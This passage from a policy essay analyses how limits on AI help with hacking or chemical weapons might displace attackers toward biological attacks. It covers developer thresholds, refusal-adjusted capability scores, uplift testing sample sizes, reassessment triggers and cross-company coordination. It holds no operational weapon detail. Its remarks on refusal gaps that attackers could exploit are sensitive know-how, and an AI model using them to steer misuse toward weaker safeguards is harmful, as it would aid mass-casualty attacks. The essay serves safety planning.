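A developer can't simply read p off its own threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, objects that OpenAI's definition of High doesn't make clear whether a model must enable 0.01% or 100% of novices to create a threat. With the invented values for h and H, and assuming everyone who creates a threat also uses it successfully, the break-even share is 1% on the first reading and 0.0001% on the second. So for a model rated High, displacement could matter very little or a great deal.

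### Should a threshold depend on how many people try?

There is a good case for thresholds that measure ability alone, because a limit on hacking may change how many people attempt a biological attack but doesn't change how good the model is at biology. On this view, displacement should inform the risk estimate and the choice of safeguards.

OpenAI's release of GPT-Rosalind-6 on 30 October shows how access can change while ability stays the same. GPT-Rosalind-6 is a biology model for approved organisations. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, with no extra training, but refuses less. On a test of biological risk knowledge, it refused 9.4% of the questions and got 78.3% right, while Astra refused 29.2% and got 63.3% right. Because the weights are the same, Astra's lower score mainly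 reflects its refusals. To keep refusals from hiding ability, OpenAI also calculates a score that treats every refusal as a correct answer. By that measure GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85%, above the 80% that OpenAI takes as a sign of High capability.

OpenAI is right not to let refusals lower a model's rating, and by the same logic the rating shouldn't rise just because more people have a reason to ask it for help. A rating that depended on the number of attackers would also be easier to manipulate. A company in a hurry to release a model could claim that very few terrorists are interested in biology, and outsiders would have no way to check this, whereas they can repeat some tests of the model's ability.

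However, the existing thresholds aren't purely about ability. Google's critical level refers to additional expected harm, which depends on how many people try and how much the model helps each of them. OpenAI defines its High threshold by ability but justifies it by the risk of more frequent terrorist attacks. Both companies also estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, and Google considers how often related events have happened. The companies could include displacement in any of these estimates without changing the thresholds.

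Suppose a developer's safeguards stop 90% of biological attempts. In the version of the earlier example that included motives, removing hacking as an option raised the number of biological attackers from 1 to 1.05. To let through no more attempts than before, the safeguards would have to stop 90.5% of them, a difference probably too small for any developer to measure. Limiting help with chemical weapons raised the number of biological attackers to about 5, so the safeguards would have to stop 98%.

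The ability-only view is correct about the rating itself, but a model's ability to help depends on whom it is helping, and displacement can change who the likely attackers are. A developer that has tested its model only with beginners knows little about how much it would help a chemist. Displacement can therefore affect which users a developer should include in its tests and when it should test again, even if the threshold stays the same.

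### Testing people skilled in other fields

OpenAI says its tests should approximate everything the adversary in its threat model could get out of the AI. For the High threshold, that adversary is a novice with a basic relevant technical background. It isn't clear whether programming counts. A professional hacker may know less biology than OpenAI's novice but be much better at getting useful work out of an AI model.

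Which groups to test depends on where the newcomers would come from. In the example with motives, former hackers make up only about 5% of biological attackers after the limit on hacking, while newcomers make up about 80% after the limit on chemical help. If the newcomers were twice as likely to succeed as the other attackers, the average chance of success would rise by about 5% in the first case and 80% in the second. So if a developer can add only one group of test subjects, people with training in chemistry would be a better choice than hackers, because they already have practical laboratory experience, which the AI trials suggest is hard to replace with a chatbot.

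Programmers are still worth testing because they are the people most likely to get agents to run specialised biology software. Their results would also show early on what less skilled users might manage once agents become easier to use. The published computer-based tests included only about 15 programmers on each task.

A proper laboratory test would be expensive. Suppose 5% of programmers succeed with the internet alone and a developer wants to know whether AI doubles that to 10%. The usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting the difference gives

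n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 431

people in each group, or about 860 in total. The largest public trial had 153. A developer could make do with fewer by measuring progress on intermediate steps, or by using easier tasks that more people complete. As in that trial, the tasks could use harmless materials and stop short of a complete process. But the less a test resembles a real attempt, the weaker its evidence about p.

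### Separate results for chemical and biological weapons

OpenAI builds safeguards against both chemical and biological threats, but it gives priority to biological tests because a biological attack could be far worse. It also uses the results of those tests as indicators for the whole chemical and biological category. This makes sense if the aim is to catch the worst danger first, but a biological test can miss a model that is unusually helpful with chemistry.

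Hersman and Nelson (2026) criticised this kind of shortcut in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, a Time magazine commentary that RAND also posted in part. They argue that the field focuses too much on a single "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglects terrorist groups and states. The technical steps behind chemical weapons, improvised explosives and non-contagious biological agents differ from those behind a pandemic virus, so each needs its own safety tests. They say some AI companies publish results on pandemics without saying whether the same models could help with a chemical or explosive attack.

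Their criticism is sound as far as testing goes, and displacement makes it stronger. Terrorists who lose one weapon tend to look for a similar one, so people interested in chemical weapons are the most likely to switch to biological ones. A developer can't estimate how many would switch from a single result that combines the two. It needs to know how much its model helps with each kind of weapon and how often the model refuses, because a large gap between chemical and biological weapons would give an attacker a reason to switch.

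Hersman and Nelson also warn that a person who tries out AI on a chemical or explosives plot could be practising for a later biological one. This escalation could happen without a limit causing it. They give no example, and the recorded cases mostly went the other way, from unconventional weapons to bombs. The warning is still useful to people who monitor accounts. A request for help with a chemical weapon is worth following up whatever the person might do next.

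Developers have begun to cover smaller attacks. Google introduced its tracked level two months after the commentary appeared, and OpenAI's governance document covers incidents with more than 50 deaths. But Google's level still groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats together.

If developers publish separate results for biological and chemical requests, attackers could see that a model refuses nearly all of the first but few of the second, and try chemical requests instead. Developers could avoid this by publishing only whether a model has crossed each threshold and giving the detailed scores to government testers. Hersman and Nelson already want companies and governments to work together more closely, because companies lack classified intelligence about attackers and governments lack the companies' data on suspicious users.

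### When to reassess

Developers reassess a model mainly when the model changes. Google fully reassesses a later version if its abilities have grown materially and that growth could undermine the earlier judgement that the risk was acceptable. OpenAI also responds to significant changes in how it offers an existing model, such as publishing the weights, if these make its earlier reports inapplicable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff and then to outside customers. A new limit on hacking doesn't make a released model better at biology, so it would probably not trigger any of these reviews.

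OpenAI could account for displacement without rewriting its rules. According to its governance document, when the company accepts a risk, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting it might no longer hold. A major new restriction in another field could be one of those conditions, particularly if several developers introduce it at once.

The reassessment could take fairly little work. The developer would estimate how many attempts the new limit stops, what the people behind them want, and which other attack they would most likely choose. It would then calculate the break-even share for a range of values of p. The developer would need new laboratory tests only if the likely newcomers were unlike anyone it had tested before, because similar people using the same model should get about the same results.

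A developer could also decide in advance how much displacement it would tolerate. For example, it might strengthen its biological safeguards whenever displacement could cancel more than a tenth of a limit's benefit. With the invented values for h and H and a diversion share of 0.009%, it would do so if more than about one in 900 diverted attempts succeeded. That figure could be wrong by a large factor, but others could see and dispute the assumptions behind it.

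A regular review would also catch changes that look harmless one at a time. Anthropic tightened Fable 5's hacking filter in July and loosened its biology filter in August, though virology stayed blocked. Together, these changes made hacking harder and some biology easier, the combination most likely to encourage displacement. Anthropic's risk reports would be a good place to look for such combinations, because they cover all its models and the company expects to publish one every three to six months.

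Estimates of p may go out of date quickly. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, Steph Guerra of RAND said in August that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", but that AI was advancing very fast in biology. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, was quoted in the Irish Times with a more alarming forecast. He expected AI's biological abilities to cause the same kind of alarm as Anthropic's Mythos model had over hacking, and thought a large-scale bioweapon incident was possible within a year. If Hausenloy is even partly right, an estimate of p made at a model's release could be badly wrong a few months later.

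### Coordinating limits across domains and companies

The safest order is to strengthen biological safeguards before restricting anything else. If a developer restricts help with hacking first and help with biology six months later, attackers who switch to biology in between will face the weaker safeguards. Timing matters even more for chemistry and biology, which a developer should tighten together, because a large share of attackers blocked from one could switch to the other.

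Strong biological safeguards can still leave some scientists with access. OpenAI limits GPT-Rosalind-6 to organisations that can show a legitimate life-science mission, a credible use and proper control over who has access. They must also have a qualified person review the model's output before it informs an experiment. This lets a company give approved laboratories more help with biology without giving any more to a hacker whose request a model has just refused. It depends on the vetting, because an attacker could do more with a stolen account at an approved laboratory than with an ordinary account.

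Coordination between companies is harder. Google says some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant developers provide similar protection. If one company restricts biology and another doesn't, a displaced attacker can use the second company's model, so p depends on the weakest adequate safeguards available anywhere. When every developer imposes the same limit on hacking, fewer hackers can get round it by switching models. The limit then prevents more hacking but also leaves more people looking for another kind of attack. The break-even share doesn't change, though the total harm on each side grows. A common limit on hacking therefore makes common safeguards for biology more important.

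OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its own requirements if another company releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the other company. The clause makes some sense when attackers can switch models, because strict safeguards achieve less if a rival model is just as capable and easier to misuse. But if OpenAI relaxed its biology requirements soon after a new industry-wide limit on hacking, it would make biological attacks easier just as more people might be looking for an alternative to hacking. OpenAI could take this into account when it judges the overall risk.

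AI developers can't do all of this alone. In August RAND (2026) announced a strategy of nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. Three restrict dangerous information and AI tools, partly through safeguards for open models. One expands screening of customers and of products that could go into a weapon. Three are meant to deter attackers by providing early warning, identifying who was responsible and responding quickly to outbreaks. The last two detect misuse by monitoring how people use AI and sharing warning signs between companies and governments.

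RAND matches the measures to the type of attacker. Cutting off materials and information may stop an individual with little money or expertise. A well-funded group can get round such barriers, so the aim is to raise the cost of an attack and the chance of getting caught. Most hackers who took up biology on their own would resemble the individual, while an organisation that moved its money from hacking to biology would be closer to the well-funded group.

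A layered strategy is especially useful against displacement because most of its measures work regardless of why someone turned to biology. A supplier that screens its customers can stop both a displaced hacker and someone who always wanted a pathogen. Screening lowers p, and a fast response to outbreaks lowers H. If these measures together cut p × H to a tenth, the break-even share becomes ten times higher, and not knowing the true diversion share matters much less.

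RAND expects some of the strategy's safeguards to take years to build and says several would be less effective if the United States acted alone. Guerra told Axios that she wants tiered access to the biological data most open to misuse, which is now largely free to use. Axios notes that such restrictions could slow scientific progress.

### Whether displacement makes limits pointless

Some people might conclude that limits are futile because a determined attacker will always find another way. The most common version of this argument is that attackers will switch to another model, and it is strongest where a good open-weight substitute exists. The cross-domain version is that limiting AI help with hacking could do more harm than having no limit, because it pushes people toward deadlier attacks.

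That is true only if the diversion share exceeds the break-even share, and for hacking it probably doesn't. If a developer dropped the limit on hacking to keep hackers away from biology, at a diversion share of 0.009% it would have to allow about 11,000 hacking attempts to avoid one biological attempt. With the invented values above and a p of one in a thousand, those hacking attempts would cause about $11 billion in expected harm, and the biological attempt about $1 billion. At a diversion share of two in a million, the developer would have to allow 500,000 hacking attempts, with $500 billion in expected harm, to avoid the same $1 billion.

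Even where displacement is substantial, dropping the limit is rarely the best response, because the developer can usually keep it and also make biological weapons harder to build. That added difficulty also protects against people who wanted a biological weapon from the start.

The argument has more force for chemical weapons. If half of the stopped chemical attempts became biological ones, and one in a thousand of those caused $1 trillion in harm, each stopped chemical attempt would add $500 million in expected harm. Very few chemical attempts would have done that much damage, so a limit on chemistry alone would make things worse. If biological safeguards cut the chance of success to one in 100,000, the added harm would fall to $5 million, and the limit would be worthwhile against any chemical attempt with an expected harm above $5 million. Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack on the Tokyo subway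 would easily exceed that amount, but many amateur plots would not.
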